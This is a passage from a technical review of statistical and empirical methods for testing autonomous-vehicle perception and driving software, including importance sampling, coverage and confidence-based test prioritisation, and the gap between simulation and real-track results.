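Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if test *x*ᵢ fails and 0 otherwise, *P* is the probability of that test in service, and *Q* is its probability in the test programme. If the programme includes a condition 50 times as often as it occurs in service, each failure under that condition counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

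Suppose the shuttle's engineers take half of 1,000 pictures from the wet-evening group:

| Group | Share in service | Share in tests | Weight | Pictures | Misses | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothes at dusk in rain | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 500 | 200 | 4.0 |
| Everyone else | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 500 | 3 | 5.9 |

The detector missed 20.3% of the people in the test, but the correct miss rate, after weighting, is 9.9 in 1,000, or about 1%.

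To estimate the overall failure rate with the same precision, this plan needs about 20% more pictures than random sampling, because 60 of the detector's original 100 misses were outside the wet-evening group, where the plan takes fewer pictures. If all the misses were inside the group, the plan would need only about one-sixtieth as many pictures as random sampling. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of pictures needed only if the engineers already know roughly where the failures are.

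The best *Q* would draw each test in proportion to *P* times the test's probability of failing, but nobody knows that probability in advance. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a paper on language models, approximates the best *Q* with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts *Q* towards the failures found so far. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, which random testing could demonstrate only with about 300,000 error-free answers.

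### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

A traffic test consists of many decisions by many drivers, and the weights of those decisions multiply. If a driver brakes hard with a natural probability of 0.001 and the test programme raises this to 0.1, the weight is 0.01. Two such decisions give a combined weight of 0.0001. If the programme altered every driver's behaviour at every moment, the weights would vary so much that a few runs could dominate the estimate.

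In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) changed ordinary driving as little as possible. The surrounding cars in their simulation follow a model built from recorded traffic. At selected moments, the car that poses the greatest danger makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability set by a neural network. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the variance of the estimated crash rate, so it learned to make the estimate precise instead of simply causing crashes.

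Most moments in traffic are uneventful, and the network learns nothing from them. Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data and joined up the critical moments that remained. On a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps. They also found that when the network learned from crashes produced by its own latest behaviour, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate, so they collected the training data with a fixed behaviour instead.

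Under ordinary conditions, the simulated automated car crashed about 1.6 times per ten million 400-metre drives on this highway. Measuring this rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary drives, which produced about 30 crashes. With the trained traffic, the same precision took 91,000 drives on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in 0.32% of these accelerated drives, roughly 20,000 times the ordinary rate, but the weights corrected the estimate for this. The weighted rates for each type of crash and the distribution of impact speeds also agreed with those from ordinary simulation.

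Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln car running the open-source driving software Autoware. A computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived as it drove on two test tracks. They reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

The comparison with ordinary simulation is strong evidence that the weighting works. The estimate is still only as accurate as the model of ordinary driving, which both methods use for *P*. Feng and colleagues also varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, so their crash rates do not cover rain or dusk. They suggest adding weather once there is enough data on it.

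### Guarantees for a limited number of tests

A weighted estimate is right on average, but a particular series of tests may have missed a rare failure with a large weight. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit on the failure rate that holds for any number of tests. They draw a share *α* of the tests from a region where they expect failures and the rest from ordinary conditions. No weight can then exceed *W* = 1/(1 − *α*), even if they have misjudged where the failures are. With a probability of at least 1 − *β*, the true failure rate is no higher than

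*Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*)/*N*) + 7*W* ln(2/*β*)/(3(*N* − 1))

where *Z* is the weighted estimate and *V* is the variance of the weighted results.

For the shuttle's 1,000 pictures in the table, *W* is about 2, and the limit at 95% confidence is 3.6%, far above the estimate of 1%. With 100,000 pictures in the same proportions, the limit would fall to 1.1%. The formula gives a looser limit than necessary for small samples. The usual binomial calculation would give a limit of about 1.7% for ten misses in 1,000 random pictures.

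Dietrich and colleagues first tested their method on a car with adaptive cruise control that had to brake behind another car. They assumed that the designers had expected the car to decelerate at 8 m/s², but it could manage only 3 m/s², so it crashed from 0.845% of the starting conditions. These conditions lay in a small region that a learned model could find, and the method's limit on the failure rate approached the true rate much faster than the usual binomial limit did. In the second test, a simulated quadrotor had to stay within a range of heights. After a million simulations, the new limit was 1.38% and the binomial limit 1.43%, against a true rate of about 1.37%. The gain was small because the learned region did not contain all the quadrotor's failures. In both tests, the researchers chose a simple distribution for the ordinary conditions instead of measuring them in service.

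Ray and Thakkar reduce the number of tests by proving that part of a program is correct. Their tool, DiSE, divides the possible inputs into regions according to the program's "if" conditions. It tests only the regions where a logic solver can't prove what the program does, and it widens its margin of error to account for any region it has neither tested nor proved.

In one DiSE example, a safety monitor can fail only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of the total. Random testing would reach this region about once in 176 runs, whereas DiSE proves the monitor correct for all other inputs with one solver call and then tests only this region. If proofs cover all but a thousandth of the inputs in service, bounding the failure rate at one in a billion takes three million runs instead of three billion.

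DiSE determined the rate exactly for 59 of 126 small programs from a verification competition, compared with 51 for a method that relied on proofs alone. Its interval was narrower than that of plain random testing on 64 programs and wider on 62. The competition does not specify how often each input occurs, so Ray and Thakkar assumed small numbers were more common.

Their tool handles programs that compute with a few whole numbers. It could perhaps certify a simple rule for when the shuttle brakes. It could not certify the detector, because the detector's input is an image with perhaps a million pixels and its code has no branch for wet evenings.

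### Dangerous regions hidden by an average

The shuttle's detector could meet a 99% target despite its failures on wet evenings. One reply is to weight failures by the harm they do. Wiesbrock follows the usual definition of risk as severity multiplied by probability. If the operator gives a miss on a wet evening ten times the usual weight, because the bus needs longer to stop, the 40 misses there count as 400, while all the others count as 60. Wet evenings then account for 87% of the total instead of 40%, so a repair there becomes urgent. But somebody has to choose the weights, and improvements in common conditions can still offset a serious danger in a rare one when both are part of the same total.

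A stricter reply is to set a limit for each group. In Wiesbrock's example, a railway system is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally large, the average is about equal to the limit, although the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock therefore requires the limit to hold for every skin colour. Testers fix the skin colour and sample all the other conditions in proportion to how often they occur for that group.

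Measuring a failure rate for each named group prevents the average from hiding any of them, but it requires many more tests. To show a miss rate of one in 100 million, each group would need about 300 million tests without a failure. An average can still hide groups that nobody has named. If the shuttle's engineers record light and rain but not clothing, their miss rate for dusk in rain will not show how much worse the detector does on people in dark coats.

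### Errors in the assumed frequencies

Software engineers call the frequencies of different inputs in service the *operational profile*. The shuttle's miss rate rose in autumn only because this profile changed. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) traces the idea of an operational profile to work by Musa in 1993 and argues that reliability assessments should include it explicitly. However, *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013), on how to divide testing effort among the parts of a program, argues that the exact profile is difficult or even impossible to know before release. It also shows that the best test plan for one profile can do badly under another.

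Engineers can respond with a *sensitivity analysis*, which replaces each assumed frequency with a range. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems that combine several language models, uses the *imprecise Dirichlet model* to do this. If *m* of *M* recorded cases belong to a group, the model puts the group's share between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* sets how cautious the estimate is. Suppose the shuttle's operator has recorded 98 pedestrians, one of them in dark clothes on a wet evening. With *s* = 2, the group's share lies between 1% and 3%, and the overall miss rate between about 1.0% and 1.8%. Recording more pedestrians would narrow these ranges.

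The operator can also start from an acceptable miss rate and calculate the largest acceptable share of pedestrians in the wet-evening group. For a miss rate of 2%, that share is about 3.6%. Staff can monitor the share in service and suspend the bus on wet evenings before it exceeds this limit.

These ranges account for the uncertainty from having too few records, but not for the error from using records from the wrong season. A June log with thousands of pedestrians might give a very narrow range that is wrong by October. The analysis also assumes that the miss rate within each group stays the same. If street lamps along the route fail, the detector may miss more people in every group, and changing the groups' shares in the calculation will not reveal the increase.

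## Do unusual inputs and unused neurons predict errors?

Estimating a failure rate takes thousands of labelled pictures, and the shuttle's camera records far more than anyone could label. If a score that needs no labels could predict the detector's errors, the operator could send only the highest-scoring pictures to the annotators. Researchers have proposed novelty, neuron coverage and the model's confidence as such scores. However, many experiments test only whether a score recognises unusual inputs, not whether it predicts errors.

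### Foreign streets and fog

The main experiment by Schmidt and colleagues measures how well their novelty detector recognizes unusual inputs. The detector compares a picture's averaged features with those of the training pictures. The researchers trained two segmentation networks, P2F and U3HS, on Cityscapes, then tested whether the detector could tell Cityscapes pictures from those in other collections. They report the AUROC, which is the AUC from earlier sections in percent, so guessing would score 50.

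The Gaussian-mixture version scored 99.78 on the Indian Driving Dataset and 99.89 on ACDC, a collection of scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. These scores are excellent for detecting a difference, but Schmidt and colleagues give no segmentation scores for either collection. The detector could have scored 99.78 even if the network had segmented the Indian streets perfectly.

For fog, they report both. They measure segmentation by the *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the network and the label assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of these scores. If the network and the label each mark 100 pixels as pedestrian and 80 of those pixels are the same, the score for that class is 80/120, or 67%. The fog is simulated, and a higher level means thicker fog.

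| Fog level | AUROC of the novelty detector | mIoU of P2F | mIoU of U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.81 | 75.79 | 58.81 |
| 0.01 | 87.21 | 73.64 | 56.18 |
| 0.02 | 98.50 | 68.49 | 51.89 |

Both networks do worse as the fog becomes easier to detect, as the first view predicts. Schmidt and colleagues report correlations of −0.93 and −0.96 between the AUROC and the two segmentation scores. But these are based on only three fog levels, and with three points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.93 in either direction about a quarter of the time. Almost anything that rises steadily with fog would also correlate with almost anything that falls with it. A better test would compare pictures with the same amount of fog and check whether the network does worse on those the detector rates as more unusual.

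The table also shows that P2F scores about 17 points higher than U3HS on the same pictures, while going from the lightest fog to the thickest lowers each network's score by only about 7 points. The same novelty score for a foggy picture therefore corresponds to very different error rates, depending on the network.

Schmidt and colleagues then added fog to Lost & Found, a collection of pictures with unexpected obstacles on the road. The AUROC for detecting the fog rose from 60.5 at the lightest level to 88.2 at the thickest. They scored the networks' obstacle detection by average precision, which rewards finding obstacle pixels without false alarms. Between the clear pictures and the thickest fog, U3HS's average precision fell from 55.8 to 50.1, but P2F's rose slightly, from 66.6 to 69.6, so a fog alarm would have been unnecessary for P2F on this task.

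In a further test, they added 50 levels of random noise and white boxes of 20 sizes to the pictures. The novelty detector's performance rose almost in step with the size of the disturbance. They did not compare its performance with the networks' mistakes, although that many levels would have tested the link with errors much better than three fog levels.

### Coverage and successful attacks

If neuron coverage measured the quality of a test set, tests that activate more neurons should reveal more errors. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They used two standard adversarial attacks, which make small changes to a picture until the network makes a mistake. To each attack they added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly over a layer, which brings more neurons above the threshold. Varying the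 term's strength, the layers it acted on and other settings produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images. The eight networks recognised digits, classified small photographs or steered a car.

Researchers compared neuron coverage with three properties of a test set: how often the attack succeeded, how natural the images looked according to two automatic measures, and how evenly the network's answers were spread. A set of altered digits that the network always calls "8" would score badly on the last property. Of the 64 results for attack success, only two showed a strong positive correlation with coverage, and 33 showed a negative one. Of the 64 for natural appearance, one was strongly positive and 44 were negative. Of the 64 for the spread of answers, three were strongly positive and 21 were negative.

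The experiment's design probably causes some of this loss. An attack is allowed to change each pixel only slightly, so changes that activate more neurons leave less room for changes that fool the network. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against making coverage the goal of a search, but weaker evidence about whether ordinary pictures with high coverage make a good test set. Harel-Canada and colleagues report only a lack of correlation and do not call coverage useless.

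*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) helps explain why coverage looked promising at first. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were almost everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural examples were very sparse there. A program that both searches for errors and raises coverage will therefore find errors almost anywhere, so its success is not evidence that raising coverage helped. DeepXplore is such a program, and its coverage term slightly reduced the number of disagreements it found.

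*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that raising coverage does not help make networks more robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment by Yan and others, who retrained networks on tests from the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter. The networks' coverage went up, but their quality did not improve accordingly. A plain gradient-based attack was also more effective than DeepHunter.

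Supporters of coverage have responded with better measures. In 2023, Yuan and others proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how the neurons in a layer vary together, and reported strong results. A critical review from 2026, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, objects that adding a test can lower NLC and that the order of the tests can change it, neither of which should happen with a coverage measure. The review also questions how the original experiments judged which test sets were better. It is still unclear whether some measure of internal activity could predict errors, but there is little evidence that the simple share of activated neurons does.

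### Ranking inputs for the annotators

An operator has to decide which inputs to label first. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared 39 ways of ranking inputs, including 24 that used neuron coverage and ten that used surprise. They tested them on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and film reviews (IMDB). They repeated each experiment on 100 separately trained models because randomness in training can change the results.

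The simplest method uses only the model's probabilities for the possible answers, known as its *softmax* output. It scores each input by subtracting the highest probability from 1, then ranks the inputs from highest score to lowest. If the shuttle's classifier gives a shape a 0.6 probability of being a pedestrian and 0.4 of being a lamp post, the score is 0.4. DeepGini, a slightly more elaborate method, subtracts the sum of the squared probabilities from 1, which gives 0.48 for the same shape.

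Weiss and Tonella scored each ranking by its *average percentage of faults detected* (APFD), which is roughly the share of the list remaining when an error appears, averaged over all the errors. A list of ten pictures with errors in first and third place has an APFD of 85%. Random order gives about 50%. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the ordinary test set and the second is for a set that also contains corrupted inputs, such as blurred pictures or misspelt reviews.

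| Ranking method | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence first | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 87.5 / 65.1 | 61.0 / 64.3 | 49.8 / 47.3 | 55.8 / 56.1 |
| Most neurons above 0.75 first | 38.6 / 45.0 | 41.3 / 45.4 | 48.6 / 46.5 | 26.5 / 30.8 |

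Confidence did best in every column of this table, and DeepGini was not significantly better. Confidence was also much faster, ranking a set of digits in about one second, compared with nearly 18 minutes for distance-based surprise. APFD scores are not directly comparable across datasets, because the best possible score falls as errors become more common. The CIFAR-10 models got about 31% of ordinary pictures wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have scored only about 85%.

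Surprise carries some information about errors, since the distance-based version beat random order everywhere. The distance-based version probably does better than the likelihood-based one because it accounts for the gap between classes. A picture close to the boundary between "pedestrian" and "lamp post" is easy to get wrong even if the training set contains many like it. The model's confidence reflects that closeness more directly than surprise does.

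Most coverage methods did about as well as random order or worse. On the film reviews, however, ranking by the *fewest* active neurons would have scored 73.5, the same as confidence. Lower activity predicted errors there, whereas coverage-based testing assumes that higher activity does.

Surprise performed better in a second task, choosing inputs to add to the training set. In this task, distance-based surprise did not differ significantly from the confidence scores. On the clothing set with corrupted pictures, both raised accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points more than adding random pictures did, although most of the other gains were below one point. This fits the first view, that unfamiliar pictures reveal gaps in the training data, even if they predict the model's current errors poorly.

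These comparisons involve classifiers, which give a probability for every input. When the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian, it draws no box around her, so there is no confidence score to rank. The engineers could search the candidate boxes that the detector rejected, but they won't find her there if it never proposed a box around her.

### Detecting failures or detecting novelty

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the disagreement to how researchers label their test inputs. Researchers often present out-of-distribution detection as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes, but then label each input by whether it is an outlier, not by whether the classifier gets it right. This penalizes a score for flagging a familiar picture that the classifier got wrong and rewards it for flagging a strange one that the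 classifier got right.

Jaeger and colleagues label the failures instead. Their measure, the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), is the error rate among the inputs that a filter lets through, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. ("Coverage" here means the share of inputs let through, not active neurons.) Suppose a classifier gets one of four pictures wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates for the one, two, three and four most confident answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52. AURC also falls when the classifier is more accurate, so a method can't improve its score by making the classifier commit extra mistakes that are easy to spot.

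They tested classifiers on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. For one classifier, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 photographs, the table compares the highest softmax probability with a novelty score based on distance from the training features. AURC values are multiplied by 1,000.

| Test inputs | Softmax confidence | Distance from training features |
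|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted pictures | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Kinds missing from training, within known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Across the study, softmax confidence was the best or nearly the best method on ordinary pictures and on every kind of change except new classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that novelty detectors are useful mainly when the new classes are far removed from the classifier's task, although the house numbers in this table are an exception.

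New classes favour novelty detectors because a classifier that has to choose among known classes is always wrong about a new one. The shuttle's detector, however, may well find a person on an unfamiliar kind of scooter, because a person is a known class. Its unusual inputs therefore don't always lead to errors.

Very high confidence scores can round to exactly 1, which erases the order among them. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, Jaeger and colleagues found that the AUC for telling errors from correct answers was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with the usual 32 bits and 69.3% with 16. An engineer who stores the shuttle's outputs in 16 bits to save space could easily and wrongly conclude that confidence predicts errors poorly.

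### Harmless novelties and confident mistakes

A novelty score can raise needless alarms, as with the carnival costume. P2F's foggy obstacles are an example with measurements. Such alarms waste annotators' time, and on the road they would make the bus slow down unnecessarily. Errors on familiar inputs are more serious. The holes that Hodge and colleagues describe lie among familiar inputs, so measuring distance to the training data is unlikely to reveal them.

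Confidence scores help find errors on familiar inputs only when the scores are low. If the classifier mistakes a woman for a lamp post with high confidence, that image goes to the bottom of the annotators' list. Weiss and Tonella also warn that softmax output typically underestimates the probability of an error, so the scores can be unreliable even when they rank inputs well. Confidence was the best of the methods they tested, but it may still not be good enough to decide when a bus should brake.

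### A test for one system

General comparisons can't show whether a score works for the shuttle. To find out, the engineers need labels for every picture in a random sample from service, including those scored as safe. If they label only the flagged pictures, they won't learn how many errors the score missed.

Suppose the engineers fix the threshold in advance and then label a new sample of 10,000 pedestrians, of whom the detector misses 100. The score flags 500 people, including 60 of the 100 missed. The miss rate is 12% among the flagged people and about 0.4% among the rest. The score is clearly useful for choosing what to label, because 500 people chosen at random would include only about five misses. The engineers should also try using plain confidence to choose 500 people, since a more complicated score is worth having only if it finds more misses.

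Whether the score is good enough as an alarm depends on what the operator requires. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, recommend writing down the requirement first and deriving the test from it. In one of their examples, a factory wants to automate as much inspection as possible while letting through fewer than one defective product in 10,000. If the shuttle's operator wants a miss rate below 0.1% among unflagged people, the score in the shuttle example fails, because 40 of the 9,500 unflagged people were missed, or about 0.4%. To show with 95% confidence that a score meets this requirement, a test would need about 3,000 unflagged people with no misses.

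Engineers have to report false alarms as well as the share of errors caught. Ouyang and colleagues propose measuring that share as the percentage of misclassified inputs whose surprise exceeds a threshold, but a threshold of zero would flag almost every input and so give nearly 100%.

They also need to break the results down by condition. If 35 of the 40 overlooked misses are people in dark clothes at dusk in rain, the score works well in general but fails in the conditions where the detector is weakest. They would have to repeat the test after every retraining, because retraining changes both the detector's errors and the features used to compute the score.

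## Do failures found with artificial inputs occur in real operation?

Frames from the shuttle's camera show scenes that occurred. Many of the failures in earlier sections came instead from altered or generated pictures or from simulated drives, and some of them may be faults of the test. The picture may show something that could not occur, or it may have no clear right answer. The simulator may differ from the real world. The model may also make a real error that does no harm because the rest of the system corrects it.

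### Pictures without a clear right answer

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, examined images from five test generators. They call an image valid if someone who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the labels the model is meant to use. A valid image need not be realistic, since a pedestrian with bright green skin is still plainly a pedestrian. Validity is only a minimum requirement, because even a valid, realistic image can lie outside the operational design domain, as a pedestrian in a blizzard does for the shuttle.

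The generators started from handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photographs, and changed each image until a classifier gave a different answer. To limit the cost, Riccio and Tonella used only images of the digit 5 and of pizza. Each generator produced 100 images from the handwritten digits, 100 from the house numbers and 20 from the ImageNet photographs, except DeepJanus, which could not handle ImageNet. Two people labelled each image, and 220 people took part in total. Riccio and Tonella discarded an image if its two labellers disagreed about whether it was valid.

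The first figure in each cell of the table is the percentage of images that people judged valid. The second is the percentage of valid images that still showed the original 5 or pizza.

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Internal coordinates of a generative model | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
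| Feature Perturbations | First layers of a generative model | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | The digit's outline | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

The two assessors agreed that 67 of Sinvad's 100 house numbers were valid, but only about six of those still showed a 5, the original label. People saw a 1 in one of the images. If the classifier also answered "1", the generator recorded a correct answer as an error. The classifier may have misread some of the other images that no longer showed a 5, but the original label can't be used to identify them.

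DeepXplore and DLFuzz usually did better because they change pixels only slightly. However, this keeps the search close to the starting pictures, and Riccio and Tonella doubt that such noise often occurs outside a deliberate attack. Generative models can produce pictures that differ more from the starting ones, but with a greater risk of changing the right answer.

Checking every image by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Each uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct the classifier's training images, and rejects any image the network reconstructs badly. The validators accepted 84% of the images and matched human judgments 78% of the time. But on DeepXplore's handwritten digits, one validator rejected 60 of the 75 images that people accepted and accepted all 18 that people rejected. Many of these digits had backgrounds that were not completely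 black, which never occurred in the training set.

Such a validator is a novelty detector. If the shuttle's engineers used one to filter their tests, it could easily discard the wet-evening tests. It would be safer for people to label at least a sample of the failures before anyone counts them.

### Repeating simulated tests on a track

In a simulated drive, the right answer is usually clear, but the roads, sensors and vehicles are only approximations. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured how much these approximations matter by repeating simulated tests with a real Lincoln car. The car ran version 3.5 of Apollo, an open-source driving system, at a California test site that they had copied in detail for the simulator.

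In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops in the road and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before stopping and how long she waited. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of her. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. They chose seven tests and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a moving platform as the pedestrian.

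| Result in simulation | Tests chosen | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated failures were useful warnings. Tests that failed in simulation led to unsafe behaviour in five of eight runs, including one collision, compared with one of 15 runs for the other tests. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but they are not fully independent because the 23 runs repeated only seven tests.

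The simulations were much weaker at predicting what would happen on the track. In one test, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres, a near miss. In another, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five track runs. With one unsafe run in 15, the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as about 28%, at 95% confidence.

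Some of the variation came from the track equipment, since staff had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings. They compared the car's paths by their largest deviation in position or timing, in metres or seconds. Simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11 on average, while repeats of the same simulation differed by 1 to 4. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator is not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

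The researchers also replayed the unsafe track runs to look for causes. The collision seems to have happened because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs the planner switched between yielding to her and overtaking her, and in one the software wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. An engineer can fix the planner's switching without knowing exactly how close the car would have come to the pedestrian, so an inexact simulation can still be worth running.

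### Virtual and physical small-scale cars

Track tests with a full-size car take a lot of time and labour. Fremont's needed about eight people, with half a day to set up and another half a day for around 25 runs. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, could run many more because they used a one-sixteenth-scale model car on an 11-metre track with a virtual copy. They tested three networks that keep a car in its lane. While each car drove, a program disturbed its camera images with one of 19 effects, such as blur, fog or changed brightness, at one of five strengths. That gave 285 pairs of virtual and physical laps, each scored by how badly and how early the car left the road.

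The physical and virtual cars scored the same in 58% of the pairs. The physical car did worse in 27% and the virtual car in 15%. In 36 further pairs, the program added an adversarial pattern designed to push the steering to one side. The scores matched in 56% of these, and the virtual car did worse in the rest. With the Chauffeur network, the virtual car left the road in eight of 12 attacks and the physical car in none. The simulator therefore overstated the effect of the attacks and, on the whole, understated the effect of ordinary disturbances.

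The changes in brightness, contrast and colour are the most relevant to a bus at dusk. Under these changes, the virtual car stayed on the road in 18 of 45 laps and the physical car in 7.

The cars passed 86 tests in simulation but failed 25 of them on the physical track. Stocco and colleagues tried to predict these failures from each network's uncertainty in simulation. They ran the network repeatedly with some neurons randomly switched off and measured how much its steering angle varied. Repeating only the 42 tests with above-median uncertainty on the track would have found 21 of the 25 failures and saved about 13 hours. But it would have missed the other four failures, which made up 9% of the 44 skipped tests. That is too many to show that a vehicle is safe.

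Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the virtual and physical cars, so part of the gap may come from differences between the networks. The fog was also digital on both cars, so the experiment can't show how either would perform in real fog.

These experiments justify treating simulated failures and simulated successes differently. A simulated failure can expose a real fault before anybody is hurt, while a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary track test. Engineers tend to stop searching after a simulated success, so a wrong one may go unnoticed until the vehicle is in service. Before they count simulated successes as evidence of safety, they need to measure how often such successes hold on the real vehicle under similar conditions.

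### Component errors and system failures

A detector's failure in a single frame often does no harm, partly because tracking software follows objects over time. Zhang and colleagues expect this software to fill the gap when sudden glare hides the vehicle ahead for one frame.

How much a tracker helps depends on whether the detector's errors are isolated or continue over consecutive frames. Suppose the shuttle's detector examines ten frames per second and misses the woman in the dark coat in 40% of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her for a whole second, in which the shuttle travels about 7 metres at full speed, would be 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. But her coat and the light are the same in every frame, so the detector may well miss her in all ten, leaving the tracker with no detection to start from.

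Testing on single pictures can also make a model look better than it is. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) tested two steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 simulated scenarios. In offline testing, a network received a fixed sequence of images and passed if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. In online testing, the network steered the simulated car, so each decision changed the next image, and it passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

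| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 4 | 9 |
| Passed offline, failed online | 22 | 17 |
| Failed offline, passed online | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both | 24 | 24 |

Offline and online tests disagreed in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and the offline test always gave the better result. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree in every image, but the car still drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Small errors add up when they all move the car in the same direction.

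These results do not contradict the glare example, because a tracker can compensate for a detector's brief failure, whereas nothing in Haq's set-up corrected the steering network's errors.

The number of online failures is probably higher than it would be in a real car, because both networks were trained on real pictures taken in sunshine, while the scenarios included simulated rain, snow and fog. Haq and colleagues also compared 92 simulated sequences with similar real ones. Autumn's average error differed by no more than 2.5 degrees between the two in 97% of the pairs, but Chauffeur's stayed within that limit in only 68%. In the other pairs, Chauffeur's error was always larger on the simulated images.

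For these networks, failing an offline test was a reliable sign of trouble, so engineers could reject a bad version without running a slow simulation, but passing was little evidence that a version would drive well. A follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), also found that offline tests often miss faults because errors do not accumulate in them. Newer planners have the same problem. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 learned driving models on 28 kinds of event, in which better offline scores did not reliably lead to better driving. The best model handled 62% of the cases, compared with 81% for a planner with hand-written rules.

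### Combining a cheap proxy with a few expensive tests

If a simulator is informative but biased, engineers can use a few real tests to learn when to trust it. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, call the cheap system the *proxy* and the one they care about the *target*. Their method looks for many different failures of the target within a fixed number of target tests:

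1. Engineers test a few random scenarios on the target. A small network, the *surrogate*, learns from the results to predict how dangerous other scenarios would be.
2. The program groups the tested scenarios into clusters. It keeps the untested scenarios that would add most to them, which are those far from every cluster or on the border between two.
3. It estimates the danger of each remaining scenario from the surrogate and the proxy together, and drops those below a chosen threshold.
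4. It sorts the rest into as many groups as there are tests in the next batch, and picks the scenario nearest the centre of each group.
5. Engineers test this batch on the target, the surrogate learns from the new results, and the program returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 3 uses a *control variate*, a standard statistical technique for improving one estimate with the help of a related quantity. Around each candidate, the program takes *n* similar scenarios with both a surrogate prediction and a proxy score, and *k* more with only a proxy score. The estimate is

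danger = *R* + *β*(*S*ₖ − *S*ₙ), with *β* = *k*/(*n* + *k*) × Cov/Var

*R* is the average surrogate prediction, and *S*ₙ and *S*ₖ are the average proxy scores in the two sets. Cov is the covariance between predictions and proxy scores, and Var is the variance of the proxy scores.

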